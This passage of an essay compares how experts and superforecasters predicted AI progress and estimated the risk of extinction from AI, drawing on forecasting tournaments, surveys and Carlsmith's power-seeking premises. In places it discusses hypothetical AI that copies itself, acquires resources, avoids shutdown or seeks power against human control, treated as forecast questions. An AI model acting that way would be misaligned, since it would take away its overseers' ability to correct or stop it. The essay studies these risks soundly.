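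Steinhardt had also registered his own forecasts in July 2022, with his reasoning, for scores in June 2023. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so neither surprised him much. He ranked himself about level with the Metaculus crowd, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and then the Hypermind forecasters. Since the XPT questions had not yet resolved, he judged those participants by how plausible their forecasts looked in light of Metaculus's forecasts a year later. The ranking favors experts over superforecasters within the XPT, but it also puts Metaculus users about level with a specialist who had thought carefully about the problem, so it was possible to get these questions right without a specialist's training.

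### Trends as an outside view

The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across the 38 questions, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works very well for carbon capture but would have failed badly on the Olympiad. So although the result shows that forecasters often depart from a trend without a good enough reason, it doesn't show that trend lines predict AI in particular better than people do.

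This matters for the argument from novelty because a forecaster who extends a trend is taking the outside view, with earlier measurements of the same quantity as the reference class. AI may have no precedent as a cause of extinction, but it has plenty of history as a technology. *AI experts'* claim to foresight partly depends on that history. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of machine-learning researchers, conceded that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but argued that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been impressively regular, and that experts could use similar trends in AI. If so, the experts' forecasts depend on precedents, contrary to step 3, and a generalist can extend the same trends.

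Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes predictions by 421 people, most of whom reported some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The survey had no comparison group of superforecasters, so it can't show whether they would have predicted better than the respondents, but it does show how people who expected rapid progress performed.

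They forecast benchmark scores well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where scores rose from 35% to 82% and the median forecast was 62%. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that some of them ignored the existing trend and reasoned from how hard the test seemed. They overestimated the result on a programming benchmark, forecasting 88% when it was 80.9%.

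They were less accurate about AI's effects on the world. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but tripling even a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models to "high", which it did. They expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there was.

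Epoch AI suggests that these forecasts were worse partly because there was less good data to extrapolate from. If that is right, step 1 applies to people with experience in AI as well as to generalists, since both become less accurate when data is scarce. Data on AI's abilities is improving every year, but no series of measurements links those abilities to human extinction.

### Accuracy and views on extinction

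So far, knowing who best forecasts AI progress does little to settle whose views on extinction to adopt, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that knowing which types of forecaster do best is a key input for weighting longer-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. With only 38 questions, the analysis could have missed a modest relationship, but it should have detected a large one.

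### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

Since the summer of 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed a new group of experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The experts differ from those in the XPT, whom the organizers had recruited for a tournament about threats to humanity. Of the 277 experts who answered the *Wave 2* survey, more than half were economists (60) or policy researchers at think tanks (97), and the others were computer scientists (63) or people from industry (57) (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between individual experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts.

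Progress continued to surprise these experts. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the scores suggest, but the experts had still expected it to take about five years. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions in that survey, and where they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

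By spring 2026 even that difference had narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports forecasts of AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

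These dates sound earlier than they are because they are conditional on AGI arriving. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, the chance that it arrives by 2050 is only 40%. The question is also about what panelists will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* credits the institute with revising an earlier report after readers found an error in how it had presented a question of this kind.

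The groups also nearly agreed about the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures length by how long a task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the increase experts had expected by December appeared within three weeks. Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks sooner than experts did, with a median date of 2028 compared with 2030.

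This convergence could simply reflect the change of experts since the XPT, but the gap also narrowed when the institute followed the same people over time. In 2025 and again nine months later, it asked them to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half. The superforecasters' shift is what one would expect if they had been too cautious about AI and were correcting for it, but it doesn't prove that the experts were right, because forecasts for 2040 can't be scored yet.

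Superforecasters also take AI's dangers seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, their median probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts. The experts' median probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. A superforecaster who accepts that fivefold difference and underestimated the pace of AI in 2022 has reason to raise their old estimate of the risk.

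Forecasters who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree about their consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the survey of June and July 2026. The median expert predicted 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters also expected rapid progress to save lives, but predicted a smaller difference between the two cases.

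More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will favor the experts by a factor of nine if he has, but the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 if he hasn't.

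## Unresolved forecasts of extinction: the 2022 tournament and the 2023 debate

The XPT's organizers could score its questions about mathematics contests and hydrogen prices within a few years. Its main questions were about catastrophe and extinction by 2100, and nobody can score those answers yet. Anyone choosing between the two groups therefore has to look at how each arrived at its forecasts and why neither persuaded the other.

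### The tournament's design and results

The XPT had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects related to existential risk. Over four stages, they first made forecasts alone and later worked in teams, explaining their reasons in writing and trying to change one another's minds.

Paying people for accuracy about 2100 is impractical, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and offered bonuses to those who predicted well and wrote persuasive explanations. If careful people tend to move toward the truth, working out the truth is a good way to predict their answers. But the method doesn't protect against a mistake that most participants share, since a person who predicts the mistake can still earn the bonus.

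The table compares the two groups' median forecasts for 2100. Catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The AI figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report on the 2023 debate by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out the nuclear war figures.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
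|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The groups disagreed much more about extinction from AI than about extinction from nuclear war when measured in percentage points, but by almost the same amount when measured as a ratio. That is a problem for the argument from novelty. If specialists were more worried than generalists mainly because AI is new, the ratio should have been smaller for nuclear weapons, which had existed for 77 years by the time of the tournament and had given specialists plenty of history to study. Neither technology has ever caused human extinction, and that may matter more to the disagreement than how new the technology is.

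Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks, so some of the disagreement wasn't specific to any one technology. About 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup. One reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

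Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This would favor the superforecasters if this skill carried over to predicting the distant future, and there is some evidence that it carries over to short-range questions. But people often assume that others share their opinions, so in a group where most estimates are low, someone with a high estimate would predict the others' forecasts badly, regardless of who was right about the risk.

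The superforecasters' low estimates also depended on when they expected advanced AI to arrive. In one survey, their median for extinction from AI was 0.225%, somewhat below the 0.38% in the table. It rose to 1% when they assumed that AGI, or AI with similarly transformative effects, would exist by 2070. A person who gave both answers could consistently think such AI at most 22.5% likely by 2070, because any higher probability, multiplied by 1%, would exceed 0.225%. Group medians don't have to be consistent in this way, but these two suggest that many superforecasters thought advanced AI was a long way off.

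By spring 2026, superforecasters on the institute's newer panel gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2047, so that part of the 2022 reasoning looks out of date. Yet even if the 2022 superforecasters had been certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, they would have put the risk of extinction from AI at only 1%, a third of the experts' median. The experts would presumably have raised their estimates too. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive therefore explain only part of the gap.

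### How the wording changes the number

The institute also surveyed members of the public, and their answers depended heavily on how it asked the question. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when they answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two versions also gave different examples of familiar probabilities, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the format and how much from the examples.

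The first answer is 750,000 times the second. At least one of the two medians must be badly wrong, and probably neither reflects a settled opinion. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on the institute's announcement in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the organizers. The employee expected it to be smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the problem agreed but replied that an effect this large could shrink a great deal and still matter.

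That seems right, because the public's two medians are nearly six powers of ten apart, while the experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI are less than one power of ten apart. A wording effect a sixth as strong, measured in powers of ten, would be as large as the whole disagreement between the groups. But a change of wording might have moved both groups together without changing the ratio between them, so the comparison between the groups is safer than the absolute numbers. Nobody has tested the experts' 3% estimate with a different wording or against an outcome.

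The reading material could also have influenced participants. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were 5%. Both groups had the same list, so it can explain the gap only if it influenced experts more.

Forecasters on most subjects would discover such errors. A weather forecaster whose chance of rain changed 750,000-fold with the format of the question would soon see which answers matched the weather. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a policy research center at Georgetown University, suggests a partial substitute for that feedback. It advises policymakers who hear about an AI risk to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the predicted outcome. The brief also shows how to turn expert assessments into two figures, Belief and Plausibility. In the standard mathematics, belief is the weight of evidence that supports a claim, and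 plausibility is the weight that doesn't count against it. If 1% of the weight supported extinction, 60% counted against it and the rest pointed neither way, belief would be 1% and plausibility 40%. Nearly every estimate in this debate, including one of 3%, would fit inside that range.

### Why so few participants changed their minds

The XPT's participants discussed their forecasts for four months and could earn money by being persuasive, but neither group changed the other's forecasts much. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if participants were behaving as Bayesians, who revise each probability according to how well the rival views predicted the evidence. They find it less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and felt freer to do so on distant questions because no result would embarrass them. Two findings fit this account.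 The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts also has an innocent explanation. Someone who believes that AI will be dangerous only after it surpasses humans should expect little trouble in the next few years and much more after that.

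Bayesians who interpret new evidence the same way can also keep disagreeing if they start from different probabilities. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% and a worried specialist at 25% hear the same new argument, and both judge it twice as likely to be available if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Each should double their odds of extinction. The skeptic moves to about 0.2% and the specialist to 40%, so the gap grows from about 25 percentage points to about 40.

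Participants gave more ordinary explanations. One remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. By then, the participant had forgotten much of the reasoning behind the forecast. Another had wanted to set up calls because comment threads seemed a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects. If these were the real obstacles, a smaller group with more time and better conversations should have come closer to agreement.

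### Eight weeks of debate in 2023

The adversarial collaboration tested this in April and May 2023. The organizers recruited 11 skeptics, who in the XPT had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to give it more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The large gap between the groups therefore resulted from how the organizers chose them. The groups also didn't divide neatly into generalists and specialists. Two skeptics were domain experts, and several concerned participants had strong public records on short-range forecasts.

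The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with AI-risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarized each other's views, then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

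Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than many writers do. They counted only extinction or a collapse that kept either the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition excluded a future in which AI took permanent control but billions of people lived on in reasonable prosperity.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
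|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 170, and the most worried skeptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. The debate doesn't account for all of that change, because GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three cited the policy response, a fourth had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose, a fifth had come to think that an AI takeover was more likely to fall short of existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

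The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that, before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The median skeptic gave 1%. The groups' disagreement therefore wasn't only about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

### Understanding the argument from novelty

In the 2023 study, each group could summarize the other's case well. This is moderate evidence against what some readers of the XPT results had suspected, that superforecasters were calm because they hadn't absorbed the arguments. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary compared how the two groups described the concerned position. Both descriptions included the argument from novelty, that base rates are hard to apply to unprecedented events with unclear reference classes.

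The skeptics could therefore state the argument and still put the risk at about 0.1%. This rules out the idea that generalists would defer to specialists once someone explained why base rates fail, though the argument could still be right. A skeptic can agree that base rates are hard to use here and still see no reason to accept a specialist's number instead.

According to the same reader, the skeptics' summary left out the point that the concerned group had put first, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. That omission matters because of how probabilities multiply. If extinction requires five independent things to happen and each is 50% likely, its probability is

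0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

If survival requires five independent things and each is 90% likely, the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Forecasters tend to give extinction a low probability if they think of it as the outcome with many requirements, and a high one if they think of survival that way. They could avoid this problem by working through the question both ways and explaining any difference between the answers. The skeptics were apparently less familiar with the concerned group's approach of asking what survival requires than with its argument about base rates.

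### The search for questions that would settle it

The organizers mainly wanted to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's estimate of the risk. They looked for ones that would resolve by 2030 and, with the participants, came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics who distrusted theoretical arguments said that a real demonstration would worry them. Concerned participants would be somewhat relieved if years went by without one. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

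It may seem disappointing that such a good question would close only a twentieth of the gap, but arithmetic limits what any question can do. Take a concerned person at 25% and a skeptic at 1%, and suppose both see a 20% chance of a theoretical breakthrough in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If the breakthrough comes, the concerned person drops to 6.2%, a figure that Rosenberg and colleagues use in an example of an informative crux. If it doesn't come, that person has to rise to 29.7%, because the two possibilities must average out to the original 25%. The skeptic never thought that safety depended on alignment research, and stays at 1% either way. The gap will be 5.2 points if the breakthrough comes and 28.7 if it doesn't, so on average it will be

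0.2 × 5.2 + 0.8 × 28.7 = 24 points,

which is exactly where it started. When two people agree about how likely an event is, they can't expect its outcome to bring them closer together on average. A crux helps only if they disagree about the event as well, and experts and superforecasters have often agreed about what AI will do in the next few years.

The breakthrough in this example affects only one of the two people, which was common among the real cruxes. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about alignment, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Progress on one group's main uncertainty would therefore often not change the other group's views.

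Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trustworthy person's change of mind would signal new information, rather than because people want to fit in. In either case, members of a group were not forming their views independently, so agreement among eleven of them is weaker evidence than eleven people reaching the same estimate separately.

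### Slow change, or replacement by a more capable species

The two groups agreed about much of AI's future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median skeptic said 2450.

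The organizers also asked about extinction or other severe harms, such as the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being, over the next thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. The longer period and the wider range of harms both make agreement easier, so the similar medians don't mean the groups agreed about extinction. Still, the skeptics' 30% shows that they weren't dismissing AI as hype, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

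The skeptics thus accepted that something unprecedented would probably happen this century, but doubted that it would soon be fatal. Rosenberg and colleagues trace this partly to the groups' different starting assumptions. Many skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. Rapid extinction would then be a startling exception, so anyone predicting it would need strong evidence. The concerned group assumed that more capable species usually displace less capable ones, which would make humanity's survival the exception and put the burden of proof on anyone who expects it.

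Both groups could therefore agree that AI is new and draw opposite conclusions. Because AI is new, it may not follow the usual pattern, but its novelty doesn't help determine which pattern is usual.

Concerned participants were also more willing than skeptics to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this meant. One asked whether the concerned group trusted long arguments on every subject or only on AI, in which case it might be making an exception for an idea it liked. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because a skeptic can point to the lack of precedent, while anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen.

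A third reader accepted that explanation but didn't think it helped the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them. This reader saw the failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records as a strong sign that the argument was inadequate. People who work on AI safety also have more reason to want the argument to be true, since that would make their work some of the most important in history.

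The point about motives is reasonable, but failure to persuade is weaker evidence than the third reader suggests. The superforecasters earned their records on short-range questions, and they in turn failed to persuade a group that included people with good forecasting records. It would help to know whether people who trust multi-step arguments forecast better or worse than people who don't, which the institute lists as a question for future research.

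### What podcast guests disagree about

The 2023 study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the source of the dispute in public arguments instead. In *Why They Disagree*, they used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI's risks. A version revised in September 2026 covers material from 2018 to March 2026. The models broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment. They then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' to find the points where the two could not both be right.

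There were 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Some disagreements depended on others, so the models also identified root disagreements, which would remain even if the guests settled everything else. For an average pair of opponents, about 40% of the root disagreements were over claims about causes, 26% over forecasts, 19% over current facts, and 11% over value judgments.

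Guests' disagreements about extinction were mostly about whether people can control what they build. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 guests, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists replied that no credible path led to superintelligence in the near future, or that AI, because people design it, would lack the drives that make evolved creatures dangerous. Koçak and colleagues describe this as a dispute about design and emergence, meaning whether AI is an artifact whose behavior its makers can foresee or a process that will keep surprising them.

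Guests who discussed jobs had a different dispute. The optimists argued that technology had always created new work to replace the old, and some pessimists answered that this pattern would fail once machines could think. The abstract of the December 2025 version of *Why They Disagree* traced disagreement about jobs to whether past theories still apply, and disagreement about extinction to design and emergence. If that is right, the claim that AI makes history useless is more central to the debate about jobs than to the one about extinction.

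The revised version contains at least one exception. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argued on the podcast that new technologies had always prompted countermeasures, as spam prompted spam filters. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, argued that humanity would get no second chance after an existential disaster. In the models' analysis, their dispute came from disagreement on three questions: whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether an ecosystem of well-behaved AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to dangers nobody can recover from. Novelty was therefore only part of the dispute.

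Across all topics, pessimistic arguments had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones had 5.47. This agrees with the 2023 finding about multi-step theory, but the difference is small, and Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may simply have felt obliged to explain themselves at greater length.

This evidence is limited as a guide to whom to trust. Podcast guests are not a sample of either experts or generalist forecasters, and the analysis counts arguments without judging their quality. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the guest never stated and the models had to infer. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which is reassuring about the extraction but not about the later step of finding where arguments conflict. Still, two very different methods produced similar results, with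 people disagreeing mainly about causes and forecasts and agreeing that extinction would be terrible.

### What outcomes could show

Human survival to 2100 would do little to settle the disagreement, because it would favor the superforecasters over the domain experts by a factor of only 1.03. Someone who now thinks the two groups equally likely to be right would then be about 50.7% confident in the superforecasters.

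A contest about many unrelated disasters could do better, and the two medians show roughly how many questions it would need. Every disaster that fails to happen favors a forecaster who said 0.38% over one who said 3% by a factor of 1.03, and every one that happens favors the higher forecaster by a factor of 7.9. The factors multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. If the true probability is p and the rival forecaster says q, the average gain in favor of the correct forecaster from each question is

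p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With p at 0.38% and q at 3%, the average gain per question is 0.0187 if the lower forecaster is correct. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total gain of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes 160 questions at that rate. If the higher forecaster is correct, the average gain is 0.036 and it takes about 83 questions. These are typical numbers, and luck could make them smaller or larger. A single disaster would cancel the evidence from about 78 questions on which no disaster occurred.

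The table repeats the calculation for the two groups' estimates of catastrophe from AI and for the final medians of the 2023 study.

| Rival estimates | Factor favoring the lower one if the event doesn't happen | Questions needed if the lower one is right | Questions needed if the higher one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3% (extinction, XPT) | 1.03 | 160 | 83 |
| 2.13% and 12% (catastrophe, XPT) | 1.11 | 45 | 26 |
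| 0.12% and 20% (existential catastrophe, 2023) | 1.25 | 14 | 4 |

The 2023 groups would be the easiest to test because they disagree the most. If a forecaster keeps giving 20% to events that almost never happen, those forecasts will soon prove too high, and a single such event would count heavily against a forecaster who gives 0.12%. Forecasts of catastrophe are also easier to score than forecasts of extinction because there would be survivors to check them. If AI killed a tenth of humanity this century, that would favor the experts by a factor of 5.6.

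But the calculation assumes that the questions are independent. There aren't 80 separate technologies that might each end the world, and questions about AI tend to depend on the same few advances. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions and views on extinction. Most of the cruxes from 2023 will resolve in 2030, and the institute leaves open how much a win for either side by then should change anyone's estimate for 2100.

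## Ways to weigh the two groups when neither is proven

A lack of proof that experts or superforecasters are more accurate about extinction risk doesn't show that they are equally accurate. People who argue that AI's novelty leaves both groups ignorant have a good reason not to treat either estimate as settled. But to justify giving the two estimates equal weight, they would also have to show that the evidence short of proof favors neither group.

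The exact weights matter less than one might expect. Suppose someone thinks that one of the two XPT medians is right, and gives the experts' median a probability w of being the right one. That person's probability of extinction from AI by 2100 should be

w × 3% + (1 − w) × 0.38%.

Weighting the two groups equally gives a combined estimate of 1.69%. Weighting the superforecasters three to one lowers it to 1.04%, and weighting the experts three to one raises it to 2.35%. An estimate below 0.5% requires giving the superforecasters more than 95% of the weight.

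Members of the same group can also disagree widely, so choosing a group doesn't fully settle which estimate to use. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the risk at 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

### Favoring the generalists

Matt Clancy had to weigh the two groups' forecasts because he was modeling whether faster science does more good than harm. He used each group's forecasts to derive a yearly risk of extinction from engineered pathogens, and the two results differed by a factor of 143. In the 2024 version of *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, he gives a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right, for three reasons.

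One way to weigh the two groups is by how well their members predicted other people's forecasts. The XPT participants who did this best were less worried about extinction. Among experts, the top fifth at this task put the risk of extinction from any cause at 1.1%, close to the superforecasters' overall median of 1%, while the bottom fifth put it at 32%. For superforecasters, the figures were 0.4% and 7%. Clancy suggests that the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments best, though people who assume that others agree with them would produce some of the same pattern.

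Clancy also suspects the worried participants of general pessimism. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least concerned third gave 0.01%. Concern about AI shouldn't affect estimates of natural disasters, so at least one of these groups seems biased. Clancy thinks the more worried group is more likely to be biased, because pessimistic people may choose to study catastrophes, while he sees no reason why overly optimistic people would take up forecasting. Tournament results would also correct forecasters who were too optimistic, but experts may not get such feedback.

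This argument has a gap, because Clancy found the pessimism by sorting participants by how worried they were about AI, not by comparing experts with superforecasters. When the organizers compared those two groups, their median forecasts for extinction from natural causes were nearly identical. Superforecasters also get weak feedback on rare events. Someone who says 0.1% when the true probability is 1% has about a 37% chance of seeing none of the events happen across 100 independent questions.

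His last reason is the record of experts on comparable questions. In one study, superforecasters and academics were about equally accurate at predicting the effects of development programs two to nine years ahead, but superforecasters gave better ranges for those effects. In another, which included no superforecasters, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 expected attacks, and the lower ends add up to 1.23. One attack occurred. If attacks are independent, that result is only about twice as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one, so it is slight evidence that the experts exaggerated.

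Clancy adds that any special knowledge the experts had should have reached the superforecasters during the tournament, since he uses forecasts made after the groups exchanged arguments. But one participant wrote in a comment on Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup.

Self-selection could have affected both medians. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters turned down his invitation because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. The most worried experts may also have stayed away, preferring to spend the time reducing the risks. If both happened often, the real gap between the groups is wider than the XPT found.

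### Favoring the specialists

Leech and Yagudin suggest that machine learning may reward expertise, mainly because forecasting what AI systems will be able to do requires understanding scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. They also give a 33% chance that a specialist with basic forecasting training and regular practice can match the best forecasters. It may be easier to teach probability to a machine-learning researcher than to teach machine learning to a generalist.

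The forecasts on one XPT question about computing fit this view. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the experts expected $65 million. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that he thought both figures would prove too low, and the superforecasters' figure would be further off.

The two groups' forecasts of what AI would be able to do were fairly close. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected it by 2060. Experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. The forecasts differed much more when Karger's team asked about consequences. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

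Generalists already roughly agree with the specialists on the questions where training in machine learning helps most, which limits what anyone gains by siding with the specialists. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, commenting on Leech and Yagudin's review, objected to choosing between the groups and recommended using both as much as possible.

### Dividing the question

One way to use both groups is to split the question into parts and ask whose knowledge is relevant to each. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, divided the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of each premise, first alone and then as a team whose members could challenge one another. Carlsmith compares their final medians, from May 2023, with the estimates in his original report.

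| Premise | What would have to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its own situation | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still seem attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
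| High-impact failures | Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to AI | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | | 5% | 0.2% |

The first three premises are mostly about technology and the market for it. The superforecasters were more worried about these than Carlsmith was, with estimates that multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. The disagreement comes from the next two premises, which multiply to 26% for Carlsmith and 1.25% for the superforecasters, a factor of about 21. These generalists accepted that AI would probably be powerful, useful and hard to align, but doubted that it would defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

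Whether to trust them on that point depends partly on questions about governments and armies, which are closer to the subjects on which superforecasters earned their records. It also depends on the technical question of how far AI surpasses human abilities. The premises therefore don't divide cleanly between the two kinds of expertise.

Carlsmith considers the sixth premise largely a question of ethics, because it concerns how bad it would be for humans to lose control permanently. A good forecasting record is little reason to defer to someone on ethics. Without this premise, the totals are 5.4% and 0.5%. None of these totals is an estimate of extinction risk, because people could lose power and survive.

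Mixing the two sets of estimates has an odd result. Someone who trusts Carlsmith on the first three premises and the superforecasters on the last three gets

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.1%,

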